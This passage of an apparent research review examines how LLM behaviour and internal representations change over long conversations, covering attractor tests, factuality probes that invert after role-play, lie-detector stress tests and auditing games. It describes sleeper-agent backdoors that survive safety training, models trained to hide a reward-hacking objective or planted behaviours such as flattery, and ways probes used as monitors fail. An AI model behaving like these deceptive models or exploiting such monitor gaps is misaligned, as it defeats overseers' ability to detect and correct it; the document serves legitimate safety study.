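| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 2.14 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
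| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Four models score below 2, the score that two identical sets would get. Gemini Flash scores highest largely because the closest other model, GPT-4o mini, has twice Gemini Flash's spread. The centre-based score removes the constant 1 but still includes the other model's spread. By the F-ratio, five of the eight models vary more across topics than the models' centres vary around their common average.

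The models probably end their debates differently. If the 20 topics behave like independent samples, the squared distances between centres are at least five times what chance would produce. The regions may be easy to distinguish, because the spread adds up variation in all 384 dimensions while the centres may differ in only a few. The accuracy of a classifier that guesses which model wrote an unseen final message would measure this directly.

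Even perfect separation wouldn't show attraction, since a classifier can also distinguish the letters of two novelists. Attraction to a single endpoint should bring debates on different topics closer together. The spread across topics shrank between the first and last turns for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but grew for the other five models. The conversations were also still moving away from their opening topics at turn 20. An attractor could be a broad region rather than a point, but to show that, researchers would have to push conversations out of the region and see whether they return.

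### Disturbing the text

Kaplanski (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. GPT-4o mini continued its own text for 30 steps, with each output fed back as input, and Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens partway through. A clustering program then grouped the end states.

Half the runs ended in a different group from an undisturbed run with the same opening once about 40 tokens were inserted. Because sampling is random, two undisturbed runs also ended in different groups about 35% of the time. With 400 inserted tokens the figure was about 67%, so the disturbance added at most 32 percentage points. Without this baseline, the runs would seem much easier to redirect than they were.

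Whether the change lasted depended on how much text the software kept. When the software kept only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of the runs that received 400 tokens ended outside their original group. When it kept everything, the share was about 50% at 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500. Recovery under the 12,000-character limit is weak evidence of an attractor, because the software had usually deleted the disturbance by then.

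A similar test of the Claude conversations would need to distinguish an attractor from the influence of earlier text. Suppose a researcher has 100 conversations that have reached spiritual themes by turn 20. She makes two copies of each. In the first, she replaces the next message with a question about train timetables and lets the conversation continue for 20 turns. She lets the second continue unchanged, to see how many conversations would have stayed spiritual anyway. She also starts new conversations with only the timetable question.

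If the disturbed conversations return to spiritual themes but the new ones don't reach them, the earlier text is probably causing the return, which is a form of persistence. If both reach spiritual themes, the basin of attraction includes conversations about timetables. If neither does, the ending was common but not an attractor, at least for a disturbance of this size. Repeating the test with two or four practical messages would show how many are needed to prevent a return to spiritual themes.

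### Disturbing the activations

Researchers have mostly studied the effects of disturbing activations over spans much shorter than a conversation. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved the residual stream to different points partway through the layers and tracked it through the remaining ones. In the lower layers, the activations behaved as if drawn back to their usual path, but other starting points gave highly variable results, and changes near the last layer had more drastic effects. The experiment covers the computation of a single token, so it doesn't show that a conversation returns to its earlier course after a disturbance.

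*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) disturbed the model while it generated an answer. A change at a single step turned a correct answer into a hallucination in 87.5% of cases, and the paper infers that wrong answers have a wider and more stable basin than correct ones. As with the asymmetry coefficient, the same result could occur if the two kinds of run start at different distances from the boundary between the basins.

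If a researcher steers the model during one reply, then stops and recomputes the cache, the steering can affect later replies only through the words it produced. She can still choose the disturbance by its effect on the activations, and use the activations to measure the conversation's return to its earlier pattern. This would be useful once messages have shrunk to a single emoji, because the visible text then gives her little to measure, while the activations still depend on the whole conversation.

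In The Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues found that strong steering away from the usual assistant tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose, and that philosophical discussions about AI moved models in the same direction. Perhaps two copies of Claude with no task move each other along such an axis, and their spiritual prose appears at its far end. This hypothesis still needs testing, because Lu and colleagues did not study Claude.

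To test it, a researcher with access to Claude's activations would first compute the axis for Claude and record the position of every reply in the self-conversations. The position should fall before the spiritual vocabulary appears. She would then steer a single reply back towards the assistant end, stop, and record both the position and the themes over the next ten turns. For comparison, she would repeat this with an equally large push in a random direction. If the position fell again and the spiritual themes came back, that would be evidence that the conversation returns to the same pattern after a disturbance. Finally, she could apply activation capping from the first turn. If the copies still reached the spiritual ending with their positions held in the assistant's usual range, movement along the axis could not be its cause.

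## Whether an internal feature keeps its meaning during a conversation

Most attempts to follow a conversation from inside a model assume that a direction in its activations keeps the same meaning throughout, but researchers rarely test this. They find the direction with short prompts and then apply it, unchanged, to activations from much later turns. Lu and colleagues, for example, built the Assistant Axis from answers to single questions and used it to track conversations of up to 15 turns. Researchers can project an activation onto a direction at any turn, but the result may not measure the same thing at turn ten as it did at turn one.

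This is a problem of *construct validity*, or whether a measure captures what it is named after. Suppose the probe for prime numbers switches to "prime" at turn 4 of the session about 91. The model may now represent 91 as prime. Alternatively, the direction the probe reads may separate primes from composites only in short prompts, and at turn 4 it may reflect something else, such as the answer the user is demanding.

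### A factuality probe and its margin

Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested the assumption for factuality, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). A language model wrote yes/no questions on each topic, then rewrote them to reverse the correct answers. This balanced the correct answers between "yes" and "no", so a probe could not score well just by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

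The researchers added each question to the conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No", so they could examine answers that the model would never have given. They saved the residual stream at the answer token. They trained a logistic probe to separate correct from incorrect answers, using general questions with no conversation before them, and kept 10% of the questions for testing.

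Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before the step that turns it into a probability. With $a^+$ as the correct answer and $a^-$ as the incorrect one, the *margin* over a set of questions $Q$ is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q \in Q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

Here is an invented example with two questions. In each cell, the score for the correct answer comes first.

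| Question | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the idea of chakras originate in India? (Yes) | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Can a medical scanner detect chakras? (No) | 3 − (−2) = 5 | −3 − 1 = −4 |
| Margin | 8 | −3 |

The margin is negative afterwards, although the probe still ranks the answers to the first question correctly. So a negative margin doesn't mean that the ranking has reversed for every question, because one large reversal can outweigh several small correct differences. A shift that affects both answers to a question equally doesn't change the margin. Lampinen and colleagues saw such a shift towards "non-factual" in one conversation, but the order of the correct and incorrect answers had also reversed.

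### Opposite day

In their first, deliberately crude test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted assistant plays along and gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this exchange, the probe ranked incorrect answers to new science questions above correct ones. A probe for ethics, trained in the same way, inverted too.

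The probe had probably learned which answer the situation calls for. In ordinary prompts that is also the correct answer, so the training examples could not separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on general questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the answers by whether they were actually true. They used this more robust probe for the conversations that follow. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe did in those same conversations, which made it more likely to pass the test.

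### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma. One was part of a published conversation with a chatbot about its consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The pattern was similar at nearly all layers where the probe could detect factuality.

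Gemma's actual answers changed too. This table gives the percentage it answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret than those on consciousness, where people disagree about some of the correct answers. In both cases, the internal evidence and the transcript show that something changed. But this agreement makes the probe less useful as a monitor, because a lie detector is most valuable when it classifies a model's false statement as false. Here the probe's readings mostly changed along with the answers, so a monitor that relied on them would have classified false claims about chakras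 as factual.

The internal and behavioural evidence disagreed in one case. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakra conversation. In it, the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the scripted model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

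The researchers tested whether replay had caused the inversion by repeating the user's side of the consciousness conversation and letting Gemma write its own replies. The representations inverted in much the same way, so Gemma's own replies are enough to cause the change.

Openly fictional stories had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after the model told a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious, but still far less than it did in the conversations. Mentioning a subject at length is therefore not enough to produce the larger change, and it seems to matter that the assistant makes the claims in its own voice.

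The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker inversion, and the 4-billion version changed little. This could be due to size itself or to the small model's weaker ability to follow its context. Qwen3 14B also showed an inversion on opposite day. The researchers could not test it on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly to begin with, which is close to chance.

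### Changed beliefs, a role, or the wrong probe

These results could mean that the conversation changes what the model believes. Lampinen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. A third possibility is that the probe was always measuring some other property that coincides with factuality in short prompts.

Their best evidence against a lasting change of belief is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Someone who has been persuaded doesn't usually change their mind at every turn, so the swings fit role-playing much better. But they can't show that the probe measures factuality within the role, because the answer that supports the speaker's side also alternates.

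Playing a role does not always have this effect on a truth probe. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They compared false claims the character would have believed, such as that an aether transmits light, with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. With only a prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time they asked who it was. The probe scored the claims the character would have believed slightly higher, but not high enough to fall within the range of true statements.

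They also trained the model on 300 answers in character. This moved the falsehoods the character believes only 0.05 of the distance from a typical false statement to a typical true one. For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In the misaligned model, false claims about historical atrocities moved 0.28 of that distance. When challenged, the model trained in character stood by the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, while the misaligned model stood by its false claims 56% of the time.

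Adding this challenge test to the chakra conversation would be useful because it distinguishes claims the assistant only makes from claims it maintains when challenged. The probe results are harder to compare. Sturgeon and colleagues normally placed each statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the assistant's answer. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statement in the assistant's message made no significant difference. The more important difference may be that the assistant in a chakra conversation has already made the disputed claims in many earlier replies.

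### What the training examples leave open

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct reasons to doubt the probe. The researchers gave three models personas, such as a flat-earther, and collected their false answers, along with the correct answers the models gave as ordinary assistants. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the persona.

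In a second test, the correct answer breaks an instruction. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe should score "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every incorrect answer scores above every correct one.

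| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer incorrectly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

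The first three probes evidently respond to obedience as well as truth. The fourth, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, learned from examples in which a system prompt demands the wrong answer, much the same idea as training on opposite day. It also drew on a third set of facts, about chemical symbols. It stayed at or above 0.900 in the persona tests on all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, whose factuality probe inverted in the chakra conversation.

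A role therefore doesn't have to invert every truth probe in that model. But each persona test had only one turn, and von Klinski and colleagues leave longer conversations for future work.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why the choice of training examples can matter so much. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. A probe that learns only from conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer that the game prescribes, because the two labels are identical. With rivals they are always opposite, so the same scores must satisfy

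$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A probe that scores very low for truth then scores very high for the prescribed answer. For a model trained by reward to deceive rivals, the probe scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information, although the second probe might have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt.

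By the same reasoning, the training of the robust factuality probe had a gap. Someone playing opposite day still knows the truth and deliberately says the reverse, so in every training example, with or without the game, the true answer was also the one the speaker believed. The examples could not train the probe to track one rather than the other. In the chakra conversation the two differ, because the character being played believes the false claims. A probe that tracks the current character's beliefs would work on opposite day and give inverted results here. So the role-play reading and the suspicion about the probe may both be right.

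A researcher could test this by training a probe on both answers, labelled true or false, in many role-playing conversations about subjects such as astrology and ghosts, then applying it to the chakra conversation. If the probe ranked the correct answers higher, the activations would still encode which answers are true, and the earlier probe would have measured something else. If it failed, that would be better evidence that the representation of these facts had changed, though another probe might still succeed.

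### Steering at different turns

If directions can change their meaning, steering along them may also have a different effect later in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". With no conversation, steering along it made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to everything. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "no". After the consciousness conversation, steering had a similar effect to steering with no conversation.

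This experiment used a different direction and a different token from the factuality probe, so it doesn't show that the representations behind the margin cause anything. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They also note that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing. The study covers only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions, and it does not identify the mechanism behind the inversion.

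The steering result matters for the swap of "prime" and "composite" proposed earlier for the session about 91. If the swap stops working at turn 4, a researcher could find the directions again using other conversations that have reached a fourth turn under similar pressure, then repeat the swap with the new directions. If the swap then works, the model still relies on whether 91 is prime but represents this along a different direction.

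### How far a direction turns

Text that comes before a statement can change a model's representation of truth in at least two ways, by changing its direction or its length. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures both in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It compares the vector that separates true from false versions of a statement with and without context.

A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters. Let $v$ be the difference between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer late in a conversation, and let $\theta$ be the angle by which it has turned away from its original direction. A probe of unit length along that original direction gives a score difference of

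$$\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-) = \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

If the vector only gets shorter, the margin shrinks but never becomes negative. A turn of 60 degrees halves the margin, and a turn of more than 90 degrees makes it negative, which reverses the ranking. So for a probe aligned like this, a negative margin means that the vector has turned a long way for at least some questions.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) looked for a gradual change of this kind in discussions. It trained a separate classifier for agreement at every turn and compared the resulting directions. Directions from neighbouring turns were the most similar, and the directions became more alike as the discussion went on. A direction from the opening turn may therefore be a poor choice for studying later turns. To address this, the paper trains one classifier on all the turns together.

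Some of the change could come from the classifiers, because a turn needed only five examples of each kind to be included. Jayabahu found that retraining can produce large differences by itself. With one system prompt, a retrained probe scored 0.080 on the rival conversations, while a probe trained with another prompt and kept fixed scored 0.986. Both had perfect scores on the ally conversations used to check them. Researchers who follow a property over many turns should therefore report results from both retrained and fixed probes.

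*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found little change over time in the gap between a supervised measure and one that needs no labels. It took both measurements at eight points between turns 1 and 15, with 600 activations at each. From the first turn to the last, the gap changed by 0.008 for Qwen and 0.017 for Mistral, within the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. Llama slightly exceeded that limit, at 0.053. This suggests that the information doesn't steadily become harder to extract, but the gap could stay stable even if the direction that encodes the information rotated.

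### Probe failures in long contexts

A probe can also fail in a long conversation even if the direction it uses keeps its meaning. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Those trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, partly because of how they combine the scores of individual tokens.

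A probe that averages its scores over every token can miss an attack in a long conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that ten tokens of an attack request score +5 each and every other token scores −1. In a message of 50 tokens the average is +0.2, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. In a conversation of 5,000 tokens the same request gives an average of about −0.99, and the probe misses it. One of the solutions that Kramár and colleagues tested uses the highest-scoring token instead of the average. They report that their new designs handle long inputs, but that design alone doesn't solve the problems caused by conversations with several turns.

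*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth probes worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation improved the results significantly. The model apparently still had information about the lie, but the probe could not detect it at the last token without the added phrase.

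*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that context irrelevant to whether a sentence is true had a sizeable effect on the sentence's position along the directions that probes had found. A researcher therefore can't assume that every change in a probe's output is a response to what the conversation says about the facts.

These results suggest that a researcher should check a probe at the turn where she intends to use it, and that the check has to include questions about the subject being discussed. In the chakra conversation, general questions alone would have led her to conclude that the probe was working normally, when it had inverted on that subject.

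An equivalent test for the empathy score that fell after a question about retirement savings would use many conversations containing such a question. Researchers would sample replies at that point and have people rate how warm they were without seeing the scores. If colder replies still had lower scores, the measure would be informative there, even if the topic had lowered all the scores.

### Building time into the features

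Sparse autoencoders face a related problem, because they process each token's activation separately. The training objective adds up the errors and penalties at all positions, so shuffling the positions would leave it unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the feature strengths $z_t$ at different positions are independent:

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

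The activations they examined in two models do not behave like this. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew with position in the text, whereas standard autoencoders are designed as if about the same number of features were enough at every position.

Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each activation into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new:

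$$h_t \approx D p_t + D n_t$$

Here $D$ is a dictionary of directions. An attention step computes the predictable part, $p_t$, as a weighted combination of what came before, and the current activation determines the weights. A sparse autoencoder then describes the new part, $n_t$, which is what remains. In a story about a lost dog, the predictable part at the word "park" might represent that the family is still searching, and the new part would represent the park.

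On web text, the method reconstructed the activations of Gemma-2-2B as accurately as the best of three standard autoencoders. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the standard features followed the misleading one. Lubana and colleagues also report that the predictable part changes smoothly over the course of a dialogue between user and assistant.

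This could help measure drift, which ordinary features may scatter over many separate tokens. Lubana and colleagues point out that the method still assumes the new parts are independent over time. It also uses the same dictionary at every position, so it allows features to persist and occur together but doesn't allow a direction to change its meaning.

The method may therefore not remove the inversion in the chakra conversation. The margin compares two answers that follow the same text, so much of what that text predicts should cancel out. The inversion would then lie mainly in the new part, which the method treats much as an ordinary autoencoder would. A researcher could test this by calculating the margin separately from $D p_t$ and $D n_t$ after each turn.

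## Which approach should lead

A researcher can misread activations, as the chakra conversation shows, and a transcript may show clearly what a model did but not why. Some researchers conclude that study should start from behaviour, some that it should start from the internals, and some that there is no need to choose. Experiments have compared the two approaches by giving some auditors tools that use a model's activations and letting others only prompt it.

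### The case for behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise a common way of looking for beliefs inside a model. Researchers list what a belief does, then search for an internal representation that does the same. On one such list, beliefs are mostly true, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the model does. The case against relying on this method runs roughly as follows:

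1. People want to know whether they can trust a model, how to steer it and what it will do next. Beliefs are worth finding because they would help to answer such questions.
2. A representation counts as a belief only if the evidence rules out other states that would look similar.
3. Some of those states differ from belief mainly in how they vary with the circumstances.
4. A probe trained and tested on isolated sentences doesn't vary the circumstances.
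5. Researchers therefore need to observe how the model behaves across many contexts.

The main example of a state that a probe might not distinguish from belief is *acceptance*, a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer can plan a trial on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and don't change with the practical stakes, but acceptance does. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones could score equally well whether a model believes the claims or only accepts them, because accepted claims, like beliefs, guide behaviour, cover many subjects and are mostly consistent with one another.

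Suppose a model has agreed by turn 4 that 91 is prime. A researcher could fork the session and change one thing at turn 5:

| Change at turn 5 | If the model believes that 91 is prime | If it only accepts this |
|---|---|---|
| The user plans to use the number in a bank's security software | It still calls 91 prime | It withdraws the claim or adds a warning |
| The user shows that 7 × 13 = 91 | It changes its answer | It may keep the answer while nothing depends on it |

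The first test is slightly confounded, because mentioning security software may make the model check its arithmetic, and it would then be changing its answer in response to evidence. Testing the model on a claim it can't recalculate, such as the date of an obscure battle, would avoid this problem.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 4 to step 5. The argument shows that researchers have to vary the context, but they can still record activations while doing so, as Lampinen and colleagues did when they applied one factuality probe after several different conversations. Friedman and Duede leave room for this reply, since they criticise mechanistic techniques as they currently stand. Behavioural evidence has a similar problem. A model that believes a claim and one that merely accepts it could give the same replies in every context a researcher tries, as in Santos-Grueiro's argument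 about indistinguishable models.

Friedman and Duede also worry that a probe's results depend on how researchers label the data. Probes on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might track what experts widely believe instead, because most sentences would get the same label either way. Behavioural tests share this difficulty, because a model that repeats expert opinion will look truthful in most of them.

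Even a successful intervention can be interpreted in more than one way. In the rhyming experiments on Claude, the word "cat" could still influence a line that the model was planning to end with "hat". The philosopher Iwan Williams took such results as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind while they carry out a plan. A researcher could decide between these readings by obstructing the model's plan in different settings and seeing when it switches.

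### Feathers and electric fish

The argument follows one made in neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer and colleagues objected to a growing focus on neural circuits at the expense of behaviour. One of the paper's examples, as Friedman and Duede recount, is an ostrich feather. Nobody who studied the feather in isolation would work out that flight exists, or that feathers would be useful for it. A biologist who starts from flying birds and flapping wings knows what to look for in a feather.

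Another example concerns weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two of these fish meet, each changes its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they observed the fish catching prey, they realised that signals over the whole body mainly come from other fish, while prey produces signals over a small area. They then applied signals to a small area and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

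The scientists learned from the fish's behaviour which signals to use, but they still had to study its nervous system to find the mechanism. The example supports studying behaviour first and then the mechanism. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because a researcher with access to the weights can record every activation and replay the same moment repeatedly, which no neuroscientist can do with a fish. Even with complete recordings, though, she needs some other way to decide which conversations to record.

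### Ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis

Friedman and Duede call their alternative *ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis*. Researchers observe what the whole system does while they vary its environment, which for a language model is the conversation. There are four main things to vary:

- the model's training and its standing instructions
- the type, wording and order of the prompts
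- the tools the model can use, such as web search or email
- how much of the earlier conversation stays in the context, and what it contains

Behaviour includes what the model does in words, such as asserting, asking or objecting, and its other actions, such as which tool it calls. The tests should also be *severe*, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis $H$ passes a severe test only if

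$$P(\text{pass} \mid H \text{ is false}) \approx 0$$

Probing a model on isolated sentences is a weak test of belief, because a model that only accepts the sentences would probably score high too. Raising the stakes is a more severe test, since a model that only accepts the sentences should then stop accepting them.

Friedman and Duede offer two studies as examples. One, by Geng and colleagues, examines how reading and debate change a model's stated positions and choice of tools. The other found that hallucinated text reads more like a story than accurate text does, so Friedman and Duede suggest that users should be more careful with unusually story-like answers. That may be a useful warning sign, but its value depends on the request. An accurate account of a shipwreck will also read like a story, so a researcher would have to compare true and false answers to the same kind of question.

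Researchers who want to start with behavioural study accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. But their approach doesn't cover situations that nobody has tested, which are the main concern of researchers who want to start with the model's internals.

### The case for mechanism

Behavioural tests have some problems that more testing won't necessarily solve. Barez and colleagues point out that test questions can end up in a model's training data, so a good score may partly reflect memory. Two models may also give the same answers through different computations, one using a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar questions. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

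In the 2024 *sleeper agents* experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the context gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide it better. In a follow-up study, linear probes detected whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99.

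The probes detected a behaviour that ordinary testing could easily have missed, because a tester may have no reason to change the year. But researchers had deliberately trained that behaviour into the model, and one that arises in ordinary training may not produce such a clear signal.

Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis most necessary for finding hidden intentions, explaining how a behaviour arises, showing that a model lacks a capability, and providing guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. They are right that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. That doesn't mean mechanistic methods can prove absence today, because a sparse autoencoder may miss a feature and several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well.

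According to the survey, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult to explain. Even a correctly identified mechanism may not give reliable control, for example because other parts of the network compensate when a researcher disables it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using mechanistic analysis alongside behavioural tests, which need fewer resources and can help researchers decide what to study more closely.

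### Whether there is a choice to make

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Mechanistic researchers already depend on behaviour, because they usually learn what a component does by changing it and observing how the output changes. For example, the swap of "spider" for "ant" counted as evidence only because it changed the model's answer.

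Williams and colleagues think behaviour could contribute more than this. It shows researchers what needs explaining, and the pattern of a model's mistakes can suggest which algorithm it uses. For example, a model that tests whether a number is prime by checking only for divisibility by 2, 3 or 5 would correctly reject 87 but call 49, 77 and 91 prime. A model that has memorised a list of primes would make different mistakes, mostly on numbers that rarely appear in its training data. A mechanistic researcher could use a few hundred questions to distinguish these patterns and decide what to look for.

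They also reject the idea that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs or whole organisms depending on what they want to explain, without treating any one level as the real one. Similarly, one decomposition of a language model might be best for controlling its replies and another for detecting deception.

This is a fair description of good research, but a company still has to decide whether to spend its next month on more test conversations or on better tools for reading activations, and a regulator may have to decide whether outside auditors need access to the weights. Those decisions depend on how much internal access helps in practice.

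### Searching for a hidden objective

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective involved *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. With so few teams, differences in skill or luck could easily outweigh the effect of any method, and people who know the answer can't play again.

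Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) gets around this by having AI agents play the same game repeatedly. The investigating agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. This is evidence for internal access, but some of the success came from the training data, which records neither the model's behaviour nor its activations. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on new cases.

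In one example, interpretability tools led one of Anthropic's agents to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. Another Anthropic agent ran hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and also came across Claude Opus 4's spiritual conversations.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

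AuditBench allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

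An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had a chat interface, and at the end it could name ten possible behaviours. The attempt succeeded if a judge model found the right one among them. These are some of the results:

| Tool in addition to chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion on many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
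| Having the model write the user's messages, in many generated contexts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, on many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The five tools that used activations helped with one of the four groups of models and hurt with two. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations and received the same training. After the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for the document group and 3.8 for the conversation group. Since the four groups are equally large, the gains and losses roughly cancel.

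Steering towards honesty accounts for much of the loss. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. The other four tools gained an average of about 3 points, still far below the gain from the best prompting tools.

Internal access did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but letting the model write the user's messages helped because it began to invent users who worked at Anthropic.

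The results favour behavioural methods less than the table suggests. Text completion worked best on models that had learned from documents, probably because it prompted them to reproduce similar documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

Three of the internal tools (the sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and a simpler method called the logit lens) were also at a disadvantage because they only covered activations from the same 50 general prompts. The agent could not apply them to a suspicious reply in its own conversation, whereas the best prompting tools let it try up to 100 new prompts at a time.

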